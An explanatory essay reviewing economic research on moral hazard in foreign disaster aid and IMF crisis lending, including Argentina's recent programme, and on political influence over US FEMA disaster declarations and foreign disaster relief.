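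The evidence on grants to households is harder to interpret. Davlasheridze and Miao found in an early version of their work that these grants reduced the share of people with insurance. But according to Landry and colleagues, the published version found that the grants increased the number of policies, as one would expect from the rule.

### Foreign aid and deaths from disasters

Evidence on governments is weaker. Raschky and Schwindt, in their study of disasters between 1980 and 2002, used death tolls to judge how well governments had protected their people. Their model explains why foreign aid could either raise or lower those tolls. The chance that people and property survive a disaster is

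*q = τY + αT*,

where *Y* is income per person, *τ* is the tax rate that pays for protection, *T* is the foreign aid per person that the country has received, and *α* is the share of this aid that improves protection. An extra dollar of aid therefore changes the chance of survival in proportion to

*α + Y × (change in τ)*.

The first term is positive. Aid may pay for flood warnings, or for roads and telephone lines that make it easier to evacuate a town. The second term is negative if the government responds by spending less of its own money on protection. It may spend less because the aid has already provided some protection, or because past generosity leads it to expect relief after the next disaster.

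Suppose a country receives an extra $10 of aid per person and $2 of it improves protection. If the government cuts its own spending on protection by $2 per person, people are as safe as before, and the government has $2 more per person to spend on other things. If it also counts on foreign relief and cuts $3, people are less safe than they were without the aid.

To find out which effect was larger, Raschky and Schwindt studied about 290 storms, 1,100 floods and 370 earthquakes. They had no data on the relief governments expected, so they used ordinary development aid from the year before the disaster as a proxy. They controlled for factors including national income, population and the strength of the event. Their instruments for aid were how often a country voted with the United States at the United Nations, its oil reserves and its natural gas production.

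Countries that had received more aid suffered more deaths from storms, whether or not the analysis used instrumental variables. For floods and earthquakes, the main estimates were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

The cost of protection may explain the difference. International agencies often forecast storms, so a government can save many lives cheaply by passing on the warning. Earthquake-resistant buildings are expensive, and if a poor government would never have paid for them, aid cannot cause it to spend less on them.

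But the result for storms is fragile. It was no longer significant when Raschky and Schwindt accounted for colonial history, or when they looked separately at aid from each of five major donors. The sample also included rich countries that give aid instead of receiving it, such as the United States, which had 34 of the storms.

The instruments are also weaker than those in the American studies. Oil would affect how many people die in a storm even if the country received no aid, because oil money can pay for sea walls or keep a ruler in power who never builds any.

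Death tolls also depend on how well rescues go after a disaster. In one set of estimates, Raschky and Schwindt estimated the chance that a country had any disaster deaths in a year separately from the number of deaths. More aid made a country more likely to have some flood deaths but reduced the number of people who died. If that is right, aid can make governments less careful and still save lives overall.

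In a later, larger study covering only developing countries, Raschky and Schwindt judged protection by how often disasters occurred as well as by how many people died. They found that past aid weakened protection. The effect seemed to be stronger in poorer countries with weaker political institutions. This fits the theory, since a government that doesn't have to worry about elections or courts loses less when its people die in a flood. But donors may also send more aid to countries whose governments are already failing, where protection would get worse even without it.

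Disaster counts are also an unreliable measure. The earlier study used the EM-DAT database, which can include a small flood just because there was a call for international help.

### Is the aid too small to matter?

The main objection to the view that expected relief reduces prevention and insurance is that foreign aid covers little of the damage. After a large disaster, the increase in aid typically covers only about 3% of the losses, and few governments would leave a city unprotected because they expected so little help.

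American disaster relief as a whole is far more generous than foreign disaster aid. Kousky and colleagues report that federal relief covered 6.2% of the damage from Hurricane Diane and its floods in 1955, but roughly 70% of the damage from the 2005 hurricane season and other disasters through 2008. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, it covered 75%. So American towns and states have much more reason to count on relief than most governments that depend on foreign donors.

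American relief is also small for a single household, however. The average flood grant equals only about 2% of the average household's insurance cover, and it reduces that cover by about 3%. Small amounts of aid can therefore affect behaviour, but only slightly.

The Florida study even suggests that small grants might encourage people to buy insurance. Cover fell by about $18,800 the following year in areas where the average grant was in the top quarter by size, and rose by about $20,600 where it was in the bottom quarter, though these estimates are imprecise. Kousky and colleagues suggest that a small grant shows people how little the government will pay. If finance ministers learn in the same way, a disappointing response from donors could make them more careful, but this is speculative.

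Some rescues were also far larger than the 3% average. Hurricane Mitch killed 5,600 people in Honduras in 1998 and caused an estimated $3.8 billion in losses. Raschky and Schwindt note that development aid to Honduras rose from $361 million in 1997 to $1.7 billion in 1999. The increase equals about 35% of the losses, though not all of it was necessarily for hurricane damage. In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to spend 6 on prevention, the state changed its decision if aid exceeded 25%. Governments in the region may have been more aware of the aid to Honduras than of the average.

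### From households to governments

Some of the American findings probably apply to governments. Farmers bought less insurance even though Congress had to approve disaster payments each time and could have refused. Foreign aid is similarly uncertain, so the lack of a binding promise to help doesn't rule out moral hazard. Deryugina and Kirwan think foreign aid is very likely to have a similar effect.

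Most of the American evidence suggests a much smaller response than the one possible in Cohen and Werker's model, where a government that expects to be rescued may cut protection to almost nothing. Homeowners reduced their cover by a few percent, and farmers moved to cheaper plans but kept their land insured. A government that expects help might likewise delay repairs to a levee without abandoning its flood defences.

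It is less clear that people who buy less insurance also take fewer precautions. Landry and colleagues review surveys with conflicting results. Botzen and colleagues (2019) found that New York City homeowners who expected federal aid were less likely to raise their houses above flood level, but Osberghaus (2015) found that German homeowners who expected government help did more to protect their homes. Since the link is uncertain even for people protecting their own houses, it is more uncertain for governments.

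Unlike a homeowner who risks her own savings by buying too little insurance, a government minister who spends too little on levees mostly risks other people's homes. Voters may also give the minister little credit for preparing. Ministers might therefore neglect levees even if they expected no foreign aid, so a neglected levee is weak evidence that aid caused the neglect.

Rules that work on households may be harder to apply to states. The US government can require a homeowner who receives a grant to buy insurance, and can refuse her another grant if she drops the policy. A foreign donor could make the same demand of a government, but if the government ignored it, the donor would face the Samaritan's dilemma again after the next flood.

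The closest American parallel to a country that relies on foreign aid is a town that relies on the federal government to rebuild its roads. Davlasheridze and Miao studied that kind of aid, but they measured only how much insurance residents bought and didn't look at town spending on preventive work such as drains.

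## Does IMF crisis lending encourage reckless borrowing and lending?

Disaster aid usually covers little of the damage, but a financial rescue can cover most of what a government needs. Bond prices also show each day how much risk investors think they are taking, so economists have been able to study whether these rescues encourage carelessness.

A typical rescue begins when a government has to repay foreign lenders and can't borrow the money to do it. Suppose it owes bondholders $10 billion this month and has only $4 billion. Normally it would sell new bonds to repay the old ones, but investors have lost confidence and won't buy. The IMF lends it the missing $6 billion, on conditions such as cutting the budget deficit. The bondholders get all their money back. The government avoids a default and perhaps a deep recession, but its taxpayers now owe the IMF $6 billion.

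Both sides of the original loan may therefore have been careless. Debtor moral hazard is carelessness by a borrowing government because it expects an official rescue, such as running large deficits or keeping too little foreign currency in reserve. Creditor moral hazard is carelessness by its lenders because they expect the same rescue. Each makes the other worse, since a careless government can borrow more when its lenders are careless too.

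Private lenders seem to gain from rescues. *IMF Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Lee and Shin, 2004) reports Haldane and Scheibe's finding that the market value of British banks with large loans to emerging economies rose after major IMF packages. That doesn't prove the banks had lent recklessly, because shareholders would also welcome a rescue they had never expected.

### The critics' case

In 1995 the IMF approved loans of $18 billion to Mexico. Over the next two years, money poured into emerging economies and their bond spreads fell, meaning they paid less extra interest compared with safe borrowers such as the US government. Critics argued that investors had learned from Mexico that someone would rescue them, and that the large loans to Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea during the Asian crisis of 1997 confirmed it. Robert Barro suggested that the IMF rename itself the Institute for Moral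 Hazard. According to *Does the IMF cause moral hazard?* (Dreher, 2004), the economist Charles Calomiris thought creditor moral hazard was the most harmful kind because it removed foreign banks' reasons to avoid risky countries.

In 2000 the Meltzer Commission, an advisory panel set up by the US Congress, made similar criticisms. Its majority wanted the IMF to give only short-term loans, at penalty interest rates, and mainly to countries that had met certain standards before a crisis.

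But the boom after the Mexican rescue has other explanations. Dreher describes a study by Zhang of spreads in eight emerging economies from 1992 to 1997. Once Zhang accounted for these countries' economic conditions and the money available in world markets, spreads after the rescue were no lower than expected. Another economist, Ilan Noy, pointed out that much of the new money was direct investment in businesses, and IMF loans protect a factory owner less than a bondholder.

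### What happened after Russia defaulted

In August 1998 Russia defaulted, and the IMF did not rescue it. Dell'Ariccia, Zettelmeyer and Schnabel (2002), in *Moral Hazard and International Crisis Lending*, used this to test for moral hazard. If lenders had been counting on rescues, the refusal should have made them more careful with every emerging economy. The three economists therefore predicted that spreads would rise, follow countries' fundamentals (such as debt and growth) more closely, and differ more from country to country.

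A simplified version of Lee and Shin's model shows why all three should happen together. Suppose a country has a probability *p* of a crisis, and lenders expect a rescue with probability *r* if the crisis comes. Without a rescue they lose everything. To break even on average, they need a spread of roughly

*p × (1 − r)*.

The table applies this to two countries. At first, the safer one has a 4% chance of a crisis and the riskier one 12%.

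| | Chance of rescue | Safer country's spread | Riskier country's spread | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders expect a rescue | 75% | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| Lenders doubt a rescue | 25% | 3% | 9% | 6 points |
| Lenders expect a rescue but think crises are three times as likely | 75% | 3% | 9% | 6 points |

When lenders start to doubt that a rescue will come, both spreads triple and the gap between them widens. Each extra point of crisis risk adds 0.75 points to the spread instead of 0.25, so lenders have more reason to study a country's debts before they buy its bonds.

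Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found strong evidence for all three effects. According to Dreher, they used spreads on new bonds from 54 countries and on traded bonds from 21. They left out the months of panic around the default and estimated separately how spreads related to fundamentals before and after it. In many cases, the later estimates implied significantly higher spreads than the earlier ones for the same country in the same month.

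The main problem with this test, shown in the last row of the table, is that spreads could change in exactly the same way even if nobody had changed their mind about rescues. The default might instead have convinced investors that crises were more common than they had thought. Investors who had lost money in Russia might also have started to demand more interest for the same risk.

Dell'Ariccia and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the Mexican and Asian crises had already taught investors about the dangers of emerging economies, and rating agencies had downgraded Russia earlier in 1998. Their test also rules out the same increase in perceived risk for every country. If investors had added four points to each country's crisis risk, the spreads in the example would have risen to 2% and 4%, but the gap would have stayed at two points. A reassessment that raised perceived risk more for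 risky countries than for safe ones is harder to rule out.

The same method found no increase in moral hazard after the rescues of Mexico and Asia. Those rescues may not have made lenders careless, or the method may have missed the effect, because the crises probably frightened investors while the rescues reassured them, and the two effects on spreads would have partly cancelled out. After Russia's default, fear and the loss of a hoped-for rescue both pushed spreads up. The method is therefore much more likely to find moral hazard when the IMF refuses to help than when it helps.

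Attempts to repeat the result have produced conflicting findings. Noy confirmed it with data from 15 countries. Zoli used 32 countries and different controls and found the opposite, that moral hazard increased after the Mexican rescue and did not fall after the Russian crisis. In the published version of their test, *How Do Official Bailouts Affect the Risk of Investing in Emerging Markets?* (2006), Dell'Ariccia, Schnabel and Zettelmeyer focused on the wider differences between countries, which they called consistent with creditor moral hazard "at least prior to 1998".

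### Who can expect a rescue?

Lee and Shin doubted that lenders expected the IMF to treat every country the same. They extended the Russian test by comparing countries by how likely the IMF was to rescue them, which they judged partly by each country's political connections to the IMF. They found no strong evidence that creditor moral hazard changed after Russia defaulted, but it was greater in countries with stronger connections, both before and after the default.

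This makes sense if investors saw Russia as an exception. In 1998 the IMF approved a programme for Brazil worth 600% of its quota (the sum each member contributes to the IMF), so large rescues had clearly not ended. There is separate evidence that the IMF favours some politically important countries, including temporary members of the UN Security Council.

A worldwide panic can't easily explain the result of a comparison between countries, since it would affect those with and without powerful allies. But powerful allies may also offer trade or direct loans that make a crisis less likely. Lenders would then be right to worry less about these countries, even if they expected no help from the IMF.

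Lane and Phillips studied how bond spreads reacted within days of 22 pieces of news about the IMF in the 1990s, including rescues and increases in the amount it could lend. *Country Insurance* (Cordella and Levy Yeyati, 2004) reports that only two moved spreads in the way moral hazard would predict, and one of these was the Russian default. At the usual 5% significance level, about one result in 22 would look significant by chance.

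This is weaker evidence against moral hazard than it appears, because news moves prices only if it surprises people. Dreher doubts, for example, that extra money for Indonesia in January 1998 changed anyone's view of future rescues. Haldane and Scheibe chose a different set of news events, of similar size, and found that most moved spreads as moral hazard would predict.

The cleanest evidence that investors pay more for a bond when they hope for a bailout comes from another Russian default, 80 years earlier. *Observing bailout expectations during a total eclipse of the sun* (Bernal, Oosterlinck and Szafarz, 2008) studied a Russian government bond that traded in both Paris and London. Wartime rules prevented anyone from buying it in one city and selling it in the other. Until the Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's debts in February 1918, average prices in the two cities were about the same. Afterwards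 the bond cost about 6% more in Paris.

French investors had good reason to hope for a rescue. Their government had encouraged them to lend to Russia, and 1.6 million French people owned Russian bonds. It had also repaid about half the value of Mexican bonds after an earlier default. British investors had little reason to expect such help. The bonds were otherwise identical, so the difference in price is hard to explain without French hopes of a rescue.

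However, Russia had borrowed the money years before the default. The price difference shows that these investors valued a possible rescue, not that the possibility had led anyone to lend more. They were also hoping for a gift from their own government, whereas the IMF makes loans to the country that borrowed.

### Who pays for a loan that is repaid?

Governments have to repay IMF loans with interest, so the loans may include little subsidy. *International bailouts, moral hazard and conditionality* (Jeanne and Zettelmeyer 2001) argues that the rescues of the 1990s cost other countries little or nothing. If a rescue encourages bad policies, the borrowing country's own taxpayers bear most of the cost.

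Jeanne and Zettelmeyer's *The Mussa Theorem* (2004) builds on a claim by Michael Mussa, then their boss at the IMF, that the IMF could not cause moral hazard if countries always repaid it. In their version, any change in borrowing, lending or precautions that results from IMF loans is efficient if the IMF charges enough interest to cover the risk of not being repaid and the borrowing government acts in the interest of its taxpayers.

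In one model, the IMF can lend safely where private investors can't because countries will give up more to repay it. Suppose a government owes 50 and its economy will produce 100 next year. It can credibly promise private lenders only 40% of that output, so they won't lend it the 50 it needs. If it can credibly promise the IMF 60%, the IMF can lend the 50 and expect to get it back. The rescue prevents an unnecessary collapse without anyone abroad paying for it.

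Such a rescue may still lead a government to take fewer precautions. In the earlier example, a state could spend 6 to cut its chance of losing 100 from 10% to 2%, which saved it 8 on average. If an IMF loan stopped a panic and reduced the whole loss to 40, including the cost of repaying the loan, prevention would save only 3.2, so the state would stop paying for it. Its average total cost, including prevention, would fall from 8 to 4 at nobody else's expense, whereas donors paid for the neglect when aid covered half the loss.

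This argument also undermines the tests based on spreads. Investors should charge less interest if IMF loans make disasters less severe, just as an insurer should charge less for a house near a fire station. Lower spreads therefore don't prove that anyone is being reckless. Zettelmeyer, who had co-written the Russian test two years earlier, argues with Jeanne that virtually all the tests fail to measure moral hazard for this reason.

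Their assumptions can fail, though. If the IMF charges too little for the risk, or is never repaid, other countries subsidise the borrower. Lee and Shin note that the IMF lends at much lower rates than a government in crisis could get from private investors. The lower rates alone don't prove there is a subsidy, since the IMF may be more likely than private investors to be repaid. Haldane's estimate of the subsidy is somewhat higher than Jeanne and Zettelmeyer's.

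The assumption that governments serve their taxpayers seems much more doubtful. Suppose an IMF loan reduces the loss in the example only to 80, of which 50 is repayments due after the president leaves office. Prevention would save the country 6.4, so it is still worth spending 6. But a president who cares only about costs during his term counts just the other 30. Prevention saves him only 2.4, so he doesn't spend the 6. Jeanne and Zettelmeyer's 2001 paper therefore suggests making the size and availability of loans depend on a government's policies before the crisis.

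### How borrowing governments respond

There is less research on debtor moral hazard, partly because it is hard to know what a government would have done without the IMF. Dreher concludes that the prospect of loans leads governments to spend and borrow more freely, which makes them more likely to need the IMF again.

In *International financial rescues and debtor country moral hazard*, Gai and Taylor report tentative evidence of debtor moral hazard. When the IMF expanded its emergency lending in the late 1990s, countries began to use IMF loans more, especially those whose collapse would have done the most damage elsewhere. Lee and Shin suggest instead that the IMF expanded its lending because crises had become more dangerous, and that governments may have borrowed more for the same reason.

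The promise of rescue can also encourage good policy. Cordella and Levy Yeyati consider a government weighing a reform that is unpopular now but will help the economy in several years. If a crisis caused by events abroad could wipe out the benefits, the government may not think the reform is worthwhile. A promise of help in such a crisis makes the reform more attractive. The same promise can discourage reforms meant mainly to make crises less damaging, which is the usual moral hazard. Cordella and Levy Yeyati think such insurance is most likely to help volatile economies, especially if it pays out only after shocks from abroad.

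### Argentina and the rules for very large loans

The IMF limits how much a country can normally borrow. To get more, which the IMF calls exceptional access, a country must meet four criteria:

1. It has an exceptional need for foreign money that normal loans can't meet.
2. Its debt is probably sustainable. If this is not highly probable, money from other sources must improve its chances and help protect the IMF.
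3. It is likely to regain access to private lenders in time to repay the IMF.
4. Its programme has a reasonably strong chance of success, and its government is politically able to carry it out.

These rules should limit moral hazard by preventing the IMF from lending huge sums to a bankrupt country just so it can repay private investors. In practice, they leave a lot to judgement, as Argentina shows.

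The IMF approved a $20 billion loan to Argentina in April 2025. It was the country's 23rd IMF deal, according to Reuters' *Argentina reaches IMF staff deal, opening door to $1 billion* (2026). Argentina soon missed its first target for building up foreign reserves, but the IMF completed its review in July and released about $2 billion (IMF 2025).

Before the midterm elections that October, Argentines rushed to buy dollars, and the authorities sold reserves to support the peso. The US Treasury then offered a $20 billion swap line, which let Argentina exchange pesos for dollars. Argentina used $2.5 billion of it and repaid that amount in December with an equal credit line from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank owned by central banks. The American offer fits Lee and Shin's view that lenders should consider a country's political friends as well as its finances.

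At the end of 2025 Argentina's reserves were $10 billion below the IMF's target, according to the IMF's *Argentina Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026). In May 2026 the IMF waived the missed target, lowered the next one and released another $1 billion. IMF staff judged that Argentina still met all four criteria for exceptional access (loans above the IMF's normal limits), even though they did not think Argentina's debt was sustainable "with high probability" and saw "exceptional risks" to its ability to repay.

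The targets for 2026 also became easier to meet. Morales (2026) reports in *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target* that the goal for the primary surplus, which is government revenue minus all spending except interest, fell from 2.2% of national output to 1.4%. The IMF's board is due to meet in mid-December to consider releasing another $900 million, according to *El FMI se reunirá a mediados de diciembre para habilitar el desembolso* (La Capital de Mar del Plata, 2026).

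Argentina's government has made painful changes, which is evidence against the view that it has learned to ignore the IMF's conditions. It ran primary surpluses in 2024 and 2025, its first consecutive ones in nearly two decades, and annual inflation fell from over 200% in late 2023 to about 32% by early 2026. A government relying on rescue to avoid hard choices would probably have spent more before an election. The low reserves look more like a failure to take precautions, although the IMF blames them on both earlier delays in building them up and the rush for dollars.

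Private lenders don't seem to feel safe either. Argentina's spread was still around five percentage points in May 2026. IMF staff also counted on Argentina having enough private debt to renegotiate if things went badly, so bondholders can't assume that another rescue would repay them in full.

The stronger reason for concern is the IMF's own exposure to a large borrower. By April 2026, Argentina owed the IMF more than $57 billion, or 34.5% of its outstanding loans, according to MercoPress' *IMF approves second review of Argentina program, unlocking US$1 billion disbursement* (2026). The IMF faces the Samaritan's dilemma because it would find it hard to cut off a borrower whose default would badly damage its own finances.

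Argentina's repayments also fall largely on later governments. The IMF expects them to peak at about 8% of exports in 2030, three years after the next presidential election.

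## Is disaster relief within countries driven by politics?

It is hard to prove that powerful allies help a country get emergency assistance, because countries differ in so many other ways. Comparing regions within one country is easier, because the same law covers them all. Researchers have done this mostly in the United States, where the president decides which disasters qualify for federal aid.

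### How a US disaster declaration works

A state's governor estimates the damage and asks for federal help. FEMA staff then oversee an assessment that lists the counties in need and the cost per resident in each. The governor uses this assessment to apply for a disaster declaration, which the president approves or refuses. *Bureaucracy and Political Bias* (Farkas and Kim, 2025) explains that the president can skip the assessment after some extreme disasters.

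FEMA's main programme pays at least 75% of the cost of emergency work and repairs to public property, or roughly $30 billion a year (Frank 2026, *It’s three times harder for blue states to get disaster funding*). FEMA compares the estimated cost with a threshold based on the state's population, but its grants to households have no fixed threshold.

The thresholds are only advisory. The president has complete discretion, and states can't challenge a refusal in court. But Frank found that from 2007 until Donald Trump's second term, presidents approved every request to the main programme that exceeded FEMA's threshold. In those years, politics could still affect which governors asked for help, how FEMA assessed the damage, and what happened to requests that fell short.

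### Swing states and committee seats

Garrett and Sobel (2003) made the best-known claim about American relief in *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments*, which covers 1991 to 1999. They found that presidents declared more disasters in states that mattered to their re-election, and that FEMA spent more in states with members on the congressional committees that oversee it. They attributed nearly half of all relief to politics.

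*The Political Economy of FEMA* repeated the analysis for the short period between FEMA's move into the Department of Homeland Security and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Politically important states still got more disaster declarations, but committee seats no longer brought in more money. If that lasted, it is a problem for Kousky and colleagues' study of flood insurance from 2000 to 2011, which used committee seats to predict aid.

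The accuracy of an estimate like "nearly half" depends on how well need is measured. In *Political Disaster*, Reeves used insurance industry records to count each state's catastrophes and measure their cost. He studied all 50 states from 1981 to 2004 and judged how competitive a state was by the losing candidate's average share of the vote in the previous three presidential elections. He also controlled for income and for the party of the governor and members of Congress.

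From 1989 on, an electorally competitive state had an expected 0.87 disaster declarations a year, compared with 0.43 for an uncompetitive state with the same damage. There was no such difference before 1989. Reeves partly attributes the change to the Stafford Act of 1988, which widened the president's discretion, though Ronald Reagan left office at about the same time.

The result is only just statistically significant, and it generally disappears when Reeves uses only the latest election or experts' lists of battleground states. He suggests that presidents pay attention to long-term trends, but it would be strange for a president seeking votes to ignore the states where his own party is campaigning. Insurance records also miss a lot of flood damage, because most American flood policies come from the federal programme.

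The electoral calendar may also affect disaster declarations. Reeves' estimates imply that, for the same damage, presidents after Reagan declared about 45% more disasters in an election year than in the first year of a term. The weather doesn't follow this calendar, but the data include only four election years after 1988. In *Presidential Particularism in Disaster Declarations and Military Base Closures*, Kriner and Reeves (2015) later found that Barack Obama favoured both swing states and his party's core states in 2012.

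### Politics in the doubtful cases

Other researchers have found little sign of politics. Sylves and Búzás looked at disaster declarations from 1953 to 2003 and found that a state's partisanship did not significantly affect its chance of approval. Williamson (2017) concluded in a dissertation that presidents don't consider electoral value when they provide relief.

Some of this disagreement arises because the researchers studied different questions. A state can be competitive whichever party governs it, and Reeves also found no clear effect of the governor's party. Reeves objects that Sylves and Búzás had no objective measure of damage. Approval rates also don't reflect what happens before a state requests aid. Gasper and Reeves (2010) argue in *Governors as Opportunists* that governors of electorally important states take advantage of that importance when they ask for aid.

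In Harvard Magazine's *The Politics of Disaster*, Reeves says that need is the best predictor of a disaster declaration, "bar none", and that the question of political influence arises in marginal cases. One example is the 1994 "deep freeze" in Michigan, which brought the state less than $6 million.

Schneider and Kunze (2025), in *Disastrous Discretion*, tested whether politics influences disaster declarations, using every hurricane that struck the United States from 1965 to 2018. Hurricanes suit this test because their location and strength don't depend on who governs the area. Schneider and Kunze found no favouritism after very strong or very weak hurricanes, but areas governed by the president's party received up to twice as many disaster declarations after medium ones.

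*Disastrous Discretion* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, argues that a president can favour his allies without political damage only after storms of middling severity, because refusing help after a catastrophe or giving it when it clearly isn't needed would hurt him. The bias in that middle range was up to eight times the average estimate, so a study that lumps all storms together could easily miss it. Drought aid in Brazil shows a similar pattern. Before municipal elections, politically aligned towns are about twice as likely to receive it, but the advantage fades where conditions are extremely dry or not very dry.

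In the final version of the hurricane study, the bias accounts for 8.3% of relief spending, or about $400 million a year. This is far below Garrett and Sobel's estimate of "nearly half", and the hurricane study uses a much better method.

Politics may affect disaster relief even when the president doesn't intervene. Farkas and Kim examined 133 flood disasters since 2008 and used a model of river flows rather than damage reports to judge how badly each county had flooded. After an average flood, FEMA's assessment was 4 percentage points less likely to include a county if the president's margin of victory there was one standard deviation lower. The difference disappeared in the severest floods. It was also much smaller when a career civil servant oversaw the assessment, which suggests that some political appointees guess what the president would want. The study covers only disasters that the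 president eventually declared, so it can't show how often politics kept a whole state from getting help.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

Trump has approved disaster requests from Democratic-led states far less often in his second term than in his first. In April 2025 he refused a request from Washington state for storms and floods that, by FEMA's count, had caused $34 million in damage, more than double the state's threshold. By March 2026 he had approved 23% of requests from states with a Democratic governor and two Democratic senators, against 89% where Republicans held all three posts. The corresponding figures in his first term were 93% and 89%. Frank, who reviewed about 2,500 declarations since 1981, found no precedent for the second-term gap. Democratic-led states waited an average of 80 days for an answer, compared with 39 for Republican-led states.

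The 23% approval rate is based on few cases, since ten denials at that rate imply only about 13 decisions. But if each request had had an 89% chance of approval, the odds of three or fewer approvals would be less than one in a million, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

A lack of damage does not explain the denials either. In eight of the ten cases, FEMA inspectors had already documented heavy damage. Across all states, Trump refused nine requests to the main programme that exceeded FEMA's threshold. Six came from Democratic-led states, two from states with a mix of parties, and one from a Republican-led state, Nebraska. This adjusts only roughly for damage, and a proper adjustment would compare approval rates for requests of similar size and type. It may also understate the bias. If FEMA already assesses damage less generously in counties that oppose the president, as Farkas and Kim found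 for floods, some deserving requests never reach the threshold.

The White House denies that politics plays any part and says Trump reviews requests more thoroughly than his predecessors did. MaryAnn Tierney, a former senior FEMA official, sees a policy of declaring fewer disasters. But a stricter standard should rule out the weakest requests first, and in March 2025 Trump approved one from Oklahoma that was less than $40,000 above the threshold. He also undercut the denials when he announced aid for Tennessee and added that it was a state "which I won three times!"

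In July 2026 Trump refused $227 million in disaster aid to New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island after a February snowstorm (Frank, 2026, *Trump denies disaster aid for four Democratic-led states*). FEMA had found $84.4 million of eligible damage in New Jersey, more than four times the state's threshold. Two days earlier Trump had approved $8.6 million for Louisiana, where damage was roughly at the state's threshold.

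FEMA says East Coast states should generally handle major snowstorms themselves. That would be a neutral reason if the administration applied it everywhere, but Congress wrote into a January spending law that snowstorms "shall be eligible". The approvals two days earlier also included Wisconsin and Michigan, swing states with Democratic governors. This fits Reeves' theory better than a simple rule of punishing Democrats, though two states are too few to settle the question.

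The search for votes doesn't explain everything, however. The denials up to March overwhelmingly affected counties that had supported Trump in 2024. One was Allegany County in Maryland, which he won by 40 points, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A president trying to win votes would be unlikely to deny aid to his own supporters, so the pattern looks more like the result of a quarrel with governors.

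These cases are also hard to call marginal, since the damage was several times FEMA's threshold. Presidents may still be unable to refuse help after a great catastrophe, as Schneider and Kunze's theory predicts, but the middle range of disasters, in which politics can determine whether aid is granted, seems to have grown. The sums are modest so far. The denials up to March cost Democratic-led states about $250 million, under 1% of what the main programme pays in a year.

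Later reports point the same way. Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026) describes an Associated Press analysis that found denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states and approvals were taking longer. In August, Frank's *Democratic governors appeal Trump’s denial of disaster aid* (2026) reported that the four snowstorm states had appealed. Szalinski's *Pritzker appeals FEMA's decision to deny Illinois disaster aid* (2026) reported that Illinois appealed another refusal in November, over storms that had caused $43 million in damage.

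Brown (2026) reported in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* that states no longer know what support they can count on. In theory, this uncertainty should make them more careful. But if aid depends on who governs a state rather than on how well it prepared, states with political allies in Washington don't have this incentive to improve.

### Proposals for reform

A panel that Trump appointed has suggested raising the damage threshold so that fewer disasters qualify. CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access* reports the objection that the panel's plan would shift the burden to state and local agencies. A higher threshold might reduce moral hazard among states, because they would have to pay for more small disasters themselves. It would do little to reduce favouritism, since the president could still refuse requests that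 exceeded it.

A bill in the House of Representatives would take FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security and overhaul how it gives aid (Recamara, 2026, *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*). A House committee passed it in 2025, but it had not reached a floor vote by mid-July 2026 (Davidson, 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*). Moving the agency would not by itself limit the president's discretion. Farkas and Kim's results favour putting career civil servants in charge of damage assessments, which might make the advice the president receives more neutral.

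The Cato Institute argues that disaster relief was political long before Trump, and one of its scholars wants to abolish FEMA and leave relief to the states. That would end presidential favouritism, but governors also face elections and could favour their own supporters.

### Why relief wins more votes than prevention

Presidents have an electoral incentive to declare disasters. Reeves estimates that each declaration in an election year adds about 1.3 percentage points to the president's vote share in the affected state. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared county election results with federal spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparedness. Yet they estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

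The $15 estimate may be too high if preparedness money tends to go to places that have just had an unusually bad disaster, because damage there would probably have fallen anyway. Preparedness budgets are also small, so a modest reward from voters could be hard to detect. But even if the true saving were only $3, a government that cared about its citizens' losses would spend more on preparedness.

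Governments may therefore neglect prevention even when they expect no outside help. In the earlier example, spending 6 on prevention saved a state 8 on average. A president whose voters reward disaster relief but not levees would still rather spend the 6 on something they notice. Donors who help pay for a levee might do well to let ministers take public credit for it.

Indian voters, like American ones, reward relief. State governments run much of India's drought relief, and Cole, Healy and Werker (2012), in *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?*, compared it with rainfall. Voters punished the ruling party for bad weather, but less so when its government responded vigorously. They seemed to consider only the year before the election, and state governments were more generous with relief in election years. A drought outside an election year therefore brings less help than one with the same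 rainfall in an election year.

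## Do donors favour allies and disasters in the news?

Unlike American and Indian victims of disasters at home, victims abroad can't vote for the politicians who send them relief, so a donor government needs other reasons to help them. Compassion is one, and the government may also want to please its own voters who have seen the disaster on television, or to win favours from the stricken country's rulers.

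A donor decides whether to help and then how much to give, and politics can affect one decision without affecting the other. Suppose a government sends $50,000 to every friendly country that has a flood, ignores most floods elsewhere, and sets all its larger grants strictly by need. A researcher who looked only at the larger grants would find no favouritism.

Drury, Olson and Van Belle (2005), in *The Politics of Humanitarian Aid*, examined how the United States decided whether to give foreign disaster aid, and how much, between 1964 and 1995. They concluded that foreign policy and domestic politics were together the "overriding determinant" of this aid. Politics had a marked influence on whether the United States gave aid and some influence on the amount.

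Drury and his co-authors treated press coverage as a sign of how much a disaster mattered to Americans. Nieman Lab's *New research shows how news coverage influences countries' emergency aid budgets* (2022) mentions a finding that each extra New York Times story about a disaster was associated with another half a million dollars of American aid. But worse disasters attract more stories and more aid, so the stories may not have caused the aid. Officials who already plan to help may also alert reporters. For example, influential politicians had spoken out about Somalia before the television networks decided to cover it, though people often credit television with the American intervention there in 1992.

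### Disasters that compete with the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and American television news covered the shooting but not the storm. The US ambassador did not declare the storm a disaster, which would have entitled the victims to American relief. A storm of similar size had struck India a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered that one, and two days later the ambassador declared it a disaster.

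*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tests whether news coverage affects American relief, using data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. About 19% of the disasters received any relief from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, then part of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). A US ambassador's disaster declaration released only $25,000 at first, but the office could add more, and some of the much larger American food aid also depended on the declaration.

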